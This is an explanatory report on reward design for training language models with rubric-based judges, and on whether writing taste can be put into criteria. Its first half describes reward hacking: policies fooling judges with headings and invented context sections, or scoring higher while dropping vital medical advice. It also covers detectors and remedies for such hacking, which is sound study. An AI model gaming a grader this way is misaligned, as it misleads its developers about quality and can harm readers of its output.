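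Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the two parts of the reward. It compares early outputs with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrows down the step where it began. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs and placed its start an average of 20 steps from the reference step. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, found nothing in three of the runs. An output full of self-praise may only look odd until it is compared with one from step 10, which makes the change obvious. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

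### Edits that show what the reward favours

A developer can also test the complete reward before training by editing outputs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes such a test for a medical rubric that scores answers by a weighted sum of criteria. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each answer in a way that a policy might learn, and recorded how the reward changed.

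Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the reward barely distinguished the dangerous changes from harmless rewording. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice, mention one more medical term and still receive a higher reward.

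For the leaflet, the developer could delete the instruction about what to do after an overdose. If this lowers the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase does, the reward doesn't discourage omitting that instruction, even if the rubric has many criteria.

### Headings that fooled a judge

Some failures appear only during training. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes one found by accident among 16 runs. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was learning to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o rewarded it by comparing its answers with known ones. Around step 400, the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, as graded by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

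The model had not learned the facts. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer. Of the accepted answers, 85% lacked it. (The post's summary applies the 6.7% to the accepted answers, but its table applies it to all of them. The post doesn't explain why this sample gives a much lower accuracy than the training curve.)

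The policy had begun to use headings, bullet points and invented sections of "key context". When GPT-4o added similar formatting to the untrained model's answers, the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. A simple program that searched for the reference answer exposed the fault. A repeat test would not have, because grading the same answers five times gave nearly identical results.

Su later switched to a shorter grading prompt and never saw the problem again. But it had occurred in only one of the 16 original runs, so its absence afterwards is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it.

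### Checking the judge with a panel

Most open-ended tasks have no reference answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel never supplies the reward. It grades the same outputs with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from how they apply the criteria.

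They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Let $N$ be 1 if the training judge now credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. With $w$ as the criterion's weight, the *exploitation rate* is

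$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where both sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. Suppose the judge newly credits a leaflet for the maximum dose (3 points), missed doses (2 points) and storage (1 point), and the whole panel rejects the credit for missed doses. The exploitation rate is then 2/6, or 33%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
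|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts in medicine gave undeserved credit. By the end of training, most of the policy's new credit was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the small size of the main policy doesn't explain it. The undeserved share of new credit can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements to make, so it makes sense to log the number of undeserved credits as well.

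The difference was similar on HealthBench, which supplied neither the training prompts nor the rubrics. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with verdicts from medical experts, using a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong training judge scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members' 79.7 to 80.9. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although counting a credit as undeserved only when all three members reject it makes this less likely.

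### Three kinds of judging error

Language models sorted the 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs into three kinds, which were almost equally common.

| Judging error | Share | What it might look like in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The leaflet says to skip a missed tablet but not when |
| Treating something implied as if the text stated it | 34.6% | "Follow the schedule carefully" counts as a warning never to take two tablets together |
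| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | A general remark about alcohol counts as a warning that alcohol increases drowsiness |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Policies were getting more credit from kinds of mistakes the judges already made, and a developer could have found examples of them before the run began.

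The first row is surprising because the judges were told to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Criteria with a single claim don't rely on that instruction. A judge that has to quote its evidence would find nothing to quote for content that is only implied.

### A signal that needs no second judge

The panel is expensive because three large models have to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a signal, the *self-internalization gap*, that uses only the policy. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable those answers were for the same policy with and without the rubric in view:

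$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left[\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right]$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. If the policy instead learns to fool the judge, it moves towards a different kind of answer and the gap stops closing.

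Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge, a developer could not have used that score alone to decide when to stop training.

The method depends on the policy being able to follow the rubric when shown it. Otherwise, the policy's score with the rubric would be a poor target for comparison. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 75% with the rubric in view, compared with 25% without it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one run per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies by chance. Because the rubric defines the target, the gap can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

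### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To look for such omissions, the researchers had the same panel compare the original model with the final medical policy from the strong judge's run. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

On a scale of 1 to 7, the ratings without a rubric rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Even without a rubric, the judges had instructions that named five qualities and told them to pay special attention to false claims. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal, but all three panel members agreed on its direction.

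Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the rubrics was to blame. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria that it met fell slightly. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test their explanation by training a policy on better-balanced rubrics.

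A developer has to tell this fault apart from a judge's mistakes, because they need different repairs.

| | The judge misapplies a criterion | The rubric omits something |
|---|---|---|
| How to test for it | Compare the training judge with a panel that uses the same rubric | Compare a panel's preferences with and without the rubric |
| Warning sign | The panel rejects newly credited criteria | The panel prefers the trained policy only when it uses the rubric |
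| Example | The leaflet gets credit for a warning it doesn't contain | The leaflet contains every warning but buries them in repetition |
| Repair | A better judge or a more precise criterion | A new criterion or a limit |

In the second column, an overall impression that played no part in the reward revealed what the measured reward had missed.

### Stronger judges and randomly dropped criteria

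Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy for misapplied criteria. It also reduced the damage from incomplete rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The overall rating given without a rubric fell by 0.95 instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But those runs ended by step 475, and the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted invented rules in Liu and colleagues' longer experiments with reasoning judges. An exploitation rate that is steady for a few hundred steps may not stay steady over a thousand.

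*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cheap judge but removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. The same criteria remain for every rollout of a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" gains nothing from the summary on steps that omit that criterion. Averaged over many steps, the omissions don't change which answers have an advantage, but they add noise, especially when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers suggest, as an intuition rather than an established result, that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks.

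GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen models' outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained models' outputs independently. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Best score in the run | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
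| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria made little difference to the best score and mainly reduced the decline that followed. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover the answer. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

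Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. For the leaflet, a developer would probably want to keep the maximum dose criterion on every step, because the policy would lose no reward for leaving out the dose on steps where that criterion was dropped.

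### Criteria that count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the one vital decision with easy additions. It proposes *protocol-level rubrics*, which sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

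Suppose a leaflet's advice about missed doses has three criteria with equal weights. A leaflet that meets two of them gets two thirds of the points if the criteria are scored separately and none if they are grouped, since a group earns points only when all its criteria are met. Grouping also means that the policy gains little from learning one criterion until it often meets the others. If it already meets each of the other two 90% of the time, independently of each other, learning to meet the third adds an average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the group's points. If it meets each of them only 10% of the time, learning the third adds 1%.

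Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names something that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A model writes the groups and clauses once, before training.

The researchers tested this on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured *coverage* with HealthBench's criteria for each question, and *appropriateness* with criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

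| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from a judge that sees the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, but grouping identical criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way points add up caused part of the damage. The results can't show that it caused all of the damage, because even protocol-level rubrics left the policy far below the untrained model. Points still add up across groups, so the policy can gain by adding material for other groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little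 until a model also rewrote them.

A single overall score did as well as the groups here, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments such a score had done better than a weighted sum. The groups do let a developer see which stage of the task failed. Imitating example answers from the same dataset, with no reinforcement learning, was competitive with both. It brought appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as protocol-level rubrics. The imitating model did worse on medical and scientific exam questions, but a developer should still consider this approach.

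### When stopping early helps

In Yang and colleagues' science runs, stopping training at the right moment would have produced a higher independent score than dropping criteria did. Without dropout, the score peaked at 67.5, while the policy trained with dropout averaged 57.4 late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't locate the peak, and it can be combined with early stopping.

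The benefit of stopping early varies a great deal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, stopping at step 450 instead of step 250 lowered the panel's score by about two points, from 37.9% to 36.0%. In Yang and colleagues' science run, stopping late lowered the score by more than 20 points.

Early stopping fails when the score and quality diverge from the beginning. With the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of a repeated experiment. There was no good moment to stop, so the developer would have had to change the reward.

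### What to log and when to stop

These results suggest the following routine for a run like the leaflet's. Its intervals come from the experiments, and a developer should adapt them to the length of the run.

1. Before training, sample the starting policy a few thousand times and calculate the exposure of every known flaw, separately for hard prompts. Repair the judge for any flaw that would earn more than about one undeserved reward per step.
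2. Delete a vital instruction, add a useless one and paraphrase the text. If the deletion costs no more than the paraphrase, change the rubric before starting.
3. Set aside about 300 prompts. Every 20 to 25 steps, save the policy's answers to them, along with each criterion's verdict, the total reward and the length.
4. Have stronger judges from other model families grade the saved answers. Log their score, the exploitation rate and the number of undeserved credits. If this costs too much, log the self-internalization gap.
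5. At the same checkpoints, have judges compare the current policy with the original without using the rubric.
6. Read a few early and late answers side by side, especially the best-scoring ones on hard prompts. If a new habit appears, compare the rewards of rollouts with and without it.
7. Pause the run whenever the training score jumps suddenly, and read the answers before continuing.
8. Stop when the independent score or the gap has failed to improve for several checkpoints while the training score keeps rising. Go back to the checkpoint where the independent measure peaked.
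9. Stop as well if judges without the rubric start to prefer the original model. In that case, revise the rubric and restart from the original model, because the later checkpoints have already learned from the faulty reward.

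## Whether taste can be put into criteria

The leaflet's rubric still has no criterion for "well written", because nobody could say what evidence would show it. A designer might find that evidence by looking harder, or the quality may be one that no list of criteria can capture. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed. In October 2026, a large study tried to measure the share of people's preferences that written criteria miss.

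### Sibley's argument

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley distinguished remarks about art that anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can make, such as that a painting uses pale colours, from remarks that require taste, such as that it is delicate. By taste he meant an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. He called words such as "delicate", "graceful" and "balanced" aesthetic terms.

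Sibley accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase may be delicate because of its colour and curves, and a good critic can often point to the features responsible. But he argued that no list of ordinary features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

Taste concepts such as "delicate" lack the kinds of conditions that govern other concepts. A shape with four equal sides and four right angles must be a square. "Intelligent" has no fixed definition, but being good at chess can only count in favour of it, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud voids it. By contrast, a vase can be pale, slim and gently curved, with nothing harsh about it, and still be insipid rather than delicate. The same feature can also help one work and harm another, as when a regular metre gives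 one poem its power and makes another monotonous.

Sibley accepted that ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. Similarly, a criterion could be enough to reject a leaflet written as a single 300-word sentence, even if no set of criteria could establish that a leaflet is well written.

He also imagined a man without taste who works out rules by careful observation. This man might often say the right thing, but a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations. A rubric for good writing could fail in the same way once a policy is trained against it.

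### An objection to Sibley

If delicacy depends entirely on ordinary features, two vases that share all those features must be equally delicate. A complete description of a vase would then be enough to determine whether it is delicate, and the only obstacle to writing down a rule for delicacy would be its length. Sibley denied that complexity was the problem. He argued that even if we had exact samples of every shade and curve, the colour that makes one picture delicate might spoil another. But this shows only that a colour has no fixed effect on its own. A pawn move that wins one game of chess can lose another, and chess programs handle this by evaluating the whole position.

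Sibley strengthens the objection in a footnote, where he concedes that a full enough description of a face, with one eye red and watery, the other missing, and warts all over the nose, may by itself justify calling it ugly. He considers such cases rare, but they suggest that descriptions often fail because they contain too little detail, not because the concept has no conditions.

Sibley could reply that someone who pictures the face and finds it ugly is using taste, not following a rule. That seems right, but it matters less for a reward than for philosophy, because a developer can use criteria that don't prove a leaflet is well written. The developer does need to know how often the criteria identify the better of two leaflets, and whether they still do so after training, and only experiments can show that.

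### Critics and communities

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* extends Sibley's thesis, concluding that we have no rational basis even for ranking very similar works. But people may still agree on a ranking that nobody can justify, and David Hume based his account of taste on such agreement. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, he argued that the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* presents Hume as a forerunner of Immanuel Kant, who held that a judgement of taste is subjective but also has a kind of universality.

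On Hume's view, a developer could use good critics' choices as a standard even if the critics couldn't explain them. The difficulty is deciding who the good critics are. A developer who selects critics whose opinions seem sensible may only reproduce the developer's own taste.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind *tacit*, because "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished tacit knowledge that depends on the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle, from *collective* tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group and which people learn by taking part. He and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter. People keep changing what counts as genuine, so any fixed recipe stops working.

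Collective knowledge also matters where written rules exist. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Three ways to predict a choice

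Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgements, from which they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, programming, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They used decisions people had already made, such as whether to accept a paper, which stories to put on a best-of list and which jokes to upvote, rather than asking anyone to rate a text. About 219 million of the judgements are reactions to news outlets' tweets, so the total is less impressive than it looks. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes.

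For each task, the researchers compared three predictors. The first used only programs. The second also used written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third, the *full model*, was an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned directly from the texts and people's choices, with or without the criteria scores as extra input.

The *articulability gap* is the full model's advantage over the programs and criteria together. It estimates how much of people's shared preference can be learned from their choices but not captured in the criteria. The *verifiability gap* is the advantage of the programs and criteria together over the programs alone.

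The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a text that people preferred above one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Of the 940 measures the programs produced, 918 were text statistics such as length, and only 17, all for code, verified a property by a procedure such as running tests. One program was supposed to assess a story's plot structure and causality, but it combined the story's length, the number of paragraphs and how often words ending in -ed or -ing appeared after the opening third. It could not detect whether one event caused another, so it would be easy to exploit as a reward.

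### Missing criteria and misleading features

A poor search for criteria would make the gap look too large. The researchers therefore used four search methods, which propose criteria by examining texts and people's choices, and drew on a bank of more than 53,000 criteria from sources such as professional guidance and community rules. They then estimated how much the undiscovered criteria could add, with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the latest round of searching raised the AUC by $G$, and a share $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the estimated limit on further gains is

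$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Suppose the last round added 0.01 and one proposal in five was new. Further searching should then add at most 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025. If half the proposals were new, the limit would be 0.01. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first, so a rare but important criterion could add more.

For upvotes on short stories, raising the number of criteria from 8 to 144 increased the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levelled off at about 0.668. The search was less complete on other tasks, and in five of them the estimated limit on further gains was above 0.05. For predicting which press releases journalists pick up, the limit was 0.130 and the gap was only 0.025, so better criteria might close it completely.

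The gap can also look too large if the full model learns something irrelevant, such as a notice that a bot adds to certain posts. To find such features, the researchers scrambled the words of the texts. Any criterion that still predicted people's choices would be measuring length or vocabulary. They also compared texts of similar length or from the same period, and asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances.

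They tried these tests on a feature they had planted, a footnote mark added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. The tests identified it even when a criterion described it as a comic technique, "typographic closure after the punchline". Once the researchers knew of a misleading feature, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the predictor's scores.

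### Results by field

The *articulated share* is the part of the full model's improvement over guessing that programs and criteria also achieve. For upvotes on stories, it is

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 0.57$$

The table shows this share for ten of the tasks.

| People's choice | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
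| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Mathematics answers that the asker accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Code changes that a project accepted | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Programming answers that won a bounty | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
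| Public comments that a regulator answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Press releases that journalists picked up | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| The BBC's most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |

Criteria accounted for most of what the full model could predict about jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The strongest criteria were whether a joke has features that make people share it and whether it misdirects the reader before a reveal. Programs alone did much worse, so jokes seem easier to explain than to check with a program. The language model that applied the criteria had presumably learned a great deal about what people share, and a less knowledgeable judge may find a criterion such as "shareable" much harder to apply.

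Mathematics and programming had gaps even though developers usually treat them as checkable. Correctness checks barely predicted which mathematics answers people accepted, with an AUC of 0.55 or less, while criteria about clear and complete arguments did better. Most answers on a mathematics forum may well be correct, and if so, correctness explains little about why the asker chose one over another. But a policy in training writes many wrong answers, so a reward that imitated the forum's choices could teach it to write clear, convincing mistakes. Predicting people's preferences, even accurately, is therefore the wrong goal for a mathematics reward.

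Experts' selections were the easiest to explain with criteria, and community votes were the hardest. The gap also tended to be larger when more people contributed to a decision (a rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks), which the researchers regard as consistent with Collins's idea of collective knowledge. An expert list of the year's best very short stories showed no gap, but the full model's AUC on that list was only 0.593, so it may have had too few examples to learn the experts' taste.

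### The story result after correction

After the researchers subtracted the effects of 70 misleading features, the full model's AUC for upvotes on stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737. The articulated share therefore rises to 0.165/0.237 = 0.70, and the share that the criteria miss falls from 43% to 30%.

The corrected share may be too high because the same features were not subtracted from the 0.665 for programs and criteria. The correction also removes some real quality, since a longer story can also be better. For citations of research papers, the same correction lowers the full model's AUC to 0.773 and raises the articulated share from 58% to 82%.

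In ten of the 13 tasks with this correction, the full model did no better than programs and criteria. Spangher and colleagues say that the correction is deliberately harsh on the full model, so these ten results are inconclusive about whether there is a gap. One of the other three tasks was too close to call, so the strongest evidence for a gap comes from the remaining two, stories and citations.

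### Choosing by the stated criteria

The gap matters most to a developer when the predictors choose different texts. The researchers compared the predictors' choices in tasks where people had chosen between several texts, such as answers to the same question. When the full model and the criteria picked different research papers, the full model picked the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. The ratio was 1.5 for stories and 1.4 for accepted mathematics answers.

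They then had three language models write new texts under six kinds of instruction, which gave 18 candidates for each prompt, and added texts by people. On average, the text ranked highest by the full model stood at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the text ranked highest by the criteria stood at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. A likely reason for the difference is that the full model can learn what the criteria reward, but the criteria leave out some of what it learns.

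One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer. The story that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with full marks for rising tension and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account without dialogue, with full marks for voice and none for rising tension or payoff.

Spangher and colleagues compare this finding to Goodhart's law, but they did not train a policy on the criteria, and nobody recorded which of the new texts people preferred. The difference of ten percentile points is between two predictors, either of which could be wrong. If the full model is closer to people's taste, though, the loss could be larger in a training run.

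### From a gap to taste

Upvotes measure popularity, and a story posted early has more time to attract them. In this dataset, posting time and a story's place in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model. When the researchers also subtracted the effects of timing, the gap on stories fell from 0.097 to 0.037. When they instead compared stories from similar places in the thread, it shrank by only about 30%. Popularity explains part of the gap, but these tests can't show exactly how much.

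It may still be possible to put the rest into words. In another test, a language model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many upvotes it had received, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. It achieved an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller version of the test, reducing the descriptions to flat plot summaries made little difference. Much of what the criteria missed was evidently in what happens in a story, which is easy to describe, rather than in an indefinable quality of the prose. But the predictor had to learn from people's choices which events they liked, so the test doesn't show that anyone could write those preferences down as criteria.

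Two people also looked for common features in the texts with the largest gaps, and often named clear writing, a twist and novelty. A judge that reads one story at a time can't tell whether the idea is new, while the full model has learned from thousands of other stories. The part of the gap due to novelty may come from a lack of evidence, and showing the judge similar stories might reduce it.

Some of the unstated preference is also short-lived. When the researchers trained the full model only on jokes up to 2018, its advantage over the criteria-based predictor on jokes from 2019 and 2020 was 0.007, compared with 0.060 for the version trained on all years. The criteria-based predictor did not become outdated like this. A developer who trains a reward model on people's choices may therefore have to keep replacing it, although the full model kept its advantage in predicting which research papers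 were accepted.

An overall impression captured some of what the criteria missed. Spangher and colleagues asked a judge about the outcome for each research paper without giving it any criteria. Its answers had an AUC of 0.835 on citations. Adding them to the programs and criteria raised their AUC to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. The judge's impression did worse than the criteria on stories. The researchers don't count the citation result as putting taste into words, because a yes-or-no answer contains no reasons and the judge might have remembered which papers were well known.

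Better judges might also apply the criteria more accurately. The researchers rewrote the instructions for each of several judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which raised the AUC by at most about 0.05. The best result on stories was still 0.14 below the full model. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add little more, but this is an extrapolation. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might know criteria that the automatic search missed.

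Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what their criteria failed to predict. They try to exclude other explanations, but they do not separate shared taste from differences between individual raters, and they do not claim to have shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. For a reward designer, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, on some tasks, people's choices contain information that a long search for criteria did not recover. Whether a policy could learn from that information without exploiting the model that supplies it is a separate question.

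### What can spoil a test of taste

To test whether a grader has taste, a designer needs examples for which people's preferences are known. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe three faults in their first attempt at such a benchmark. Three experts judged 250 pairs of items from visual design and photography, branding, books and technical work, and the researchers treated the majority's choice as correct.

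In 95.6% of the pairs, the better item came first, so a program that always chose the first item would have been right almost every time without judging the items at all. Another program, which looked for a telltale word in the file names, got 91.2% right. Shuffling the order and renaming the files easily corrects both faults. On a subset of 107 pairs, shuffling reduced the share with the better item first from 91.6% to 49.5%.

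The pairs were also too easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250, and even after shuffling, all five models got every pair right in branding, books and technical work. The models made errors only on the visual pairs, where they scored between 84% and 91%. There were only 80 such pairs, so the differences between models could be chance. Wu and colleagues recommend treating a field as unmeasured, rather than solved, when every model gets full marks. Experts can also agree almost perfectly because the questions are too easy, so their agreement doesn't show that their taste is easy to measure.

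The opposite mistake is to remove all the difficult pairs. The benchmark excludes any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree, which makes the scores more stable but may discard the cases where taste is most in dispute. For the leaflet, a designer could collect pairs in which both versions are accurate and similar in length, shuffle them, and have several experienced medical writers choose independently. The designer could test a grader on the pairs where the writers agree. The designer should keep the other pairs too, because a grader that confidently prefers one leaflet when the writers are evenly split is probably scoring by a preference the writers don't share.

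## Ways of training for taste

Even if "well written" fails every test of measurability, the policy will still write its leaflets in some style, and the designer has to decide what should shape that style. The six main options range from leaving writing quality out of the reward, which relies least on judgement, to letting an editor choose every text.

### Teaching by example

The designer can collect well-written leaflets and train the policy to imitate them before reinforcement learning begins. The reward then covers only what can be measured, such as doses and warnings. Nobody measures style, and the designer's taste enters through the choice of examples. The policy can't exploit that taste, because imitation has no score that the policy could raise by writing something new.

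In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained it further with a reward model for stories. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the story from the model trained with the reward 72.4% of the time and the story from the imitation-only model 17.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Imitating novelists therefore left a lot of room for improvement. One reason may be that imitation trains the policy on good sentences but never penalizes the bad ones it writes itself. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, imitation led to more appropriate advice than any of the rubric rewards.

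Later reinforcement can also damage a style the policy has already learned. Zhang and colleagues' model, for example, got worse at creative writing when they rewarded only constraints that a program can check. The designer should therefore compare leaflets from before and after reinforcement. Training on high-scoring rollouts is probably how creature metaphors spread through OpenAI's models, so it is safer to take the examples from human writers.

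### Penalising faults that a program can count

Readers who can't say what makes a leaflet good can often name a phrase that annoys them. A program can count such phrases and subtract points for them. It measures only how often they occur, and choosing which phrases to count takes judgement.

Zero is often the wrong limit for a phrase or punctuation mark. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) compared passages from published novels with continuations by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The novelists used 0.54 dashes and 0.91 semicolons per 100 words, while the model used 0.05 and 0.15. Penalising dashes as a sign of machine writing would have moved this model further from the novelists. It makes more sense to measure the rate in good leaflets and penalise only the excess. If "please note" appears once per 1,000 words in good leaflets and four times per 1,000 in the policy's output,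 the penalty should apply to three of the four.

Counting also doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones. The same model often used weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". A program that searches for "like a" would penalise a fresh simile just as heavily. The policy may also replace a penalised phrase with an equivalent, such as "rest assured" for "don't worry". Comparing how often each phrase appears in the policy's output and in good leaflets, and repeating this during training, would catch substitutes that nobody thought to list.

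Some faults that appear during training are easy to count. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that a model trained on a fixed rubric repeated sequences of words more often and inserted non-English text into some stories. A penalty could discourage both. But the absence of these faults can't establish that a story is good, much as Sibley argued that ordinary features can't establish a judgment of taste.

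### Learning from recorded choices and outcomes

Records of how often scientists cite a paper and whether editors accept it may capture part of the articulability gap, the shared preference that written criteria miss. A grader can learn to predict citations and editors' decisions without anyone explaining the reasons for them. But both depend on more than a paper's quality.

| Record | What the grader learns to predict | What it can confuse with quality |
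|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of two papers other researchers cite more | Fame, or a popular topic |
| Publication records | The standing of the journal that accepted a paper | Editors' fashions, or an author's reputation |
| Later course of a long task | Which of two decisions led to success | Luck, skilful execution or a faulty test |

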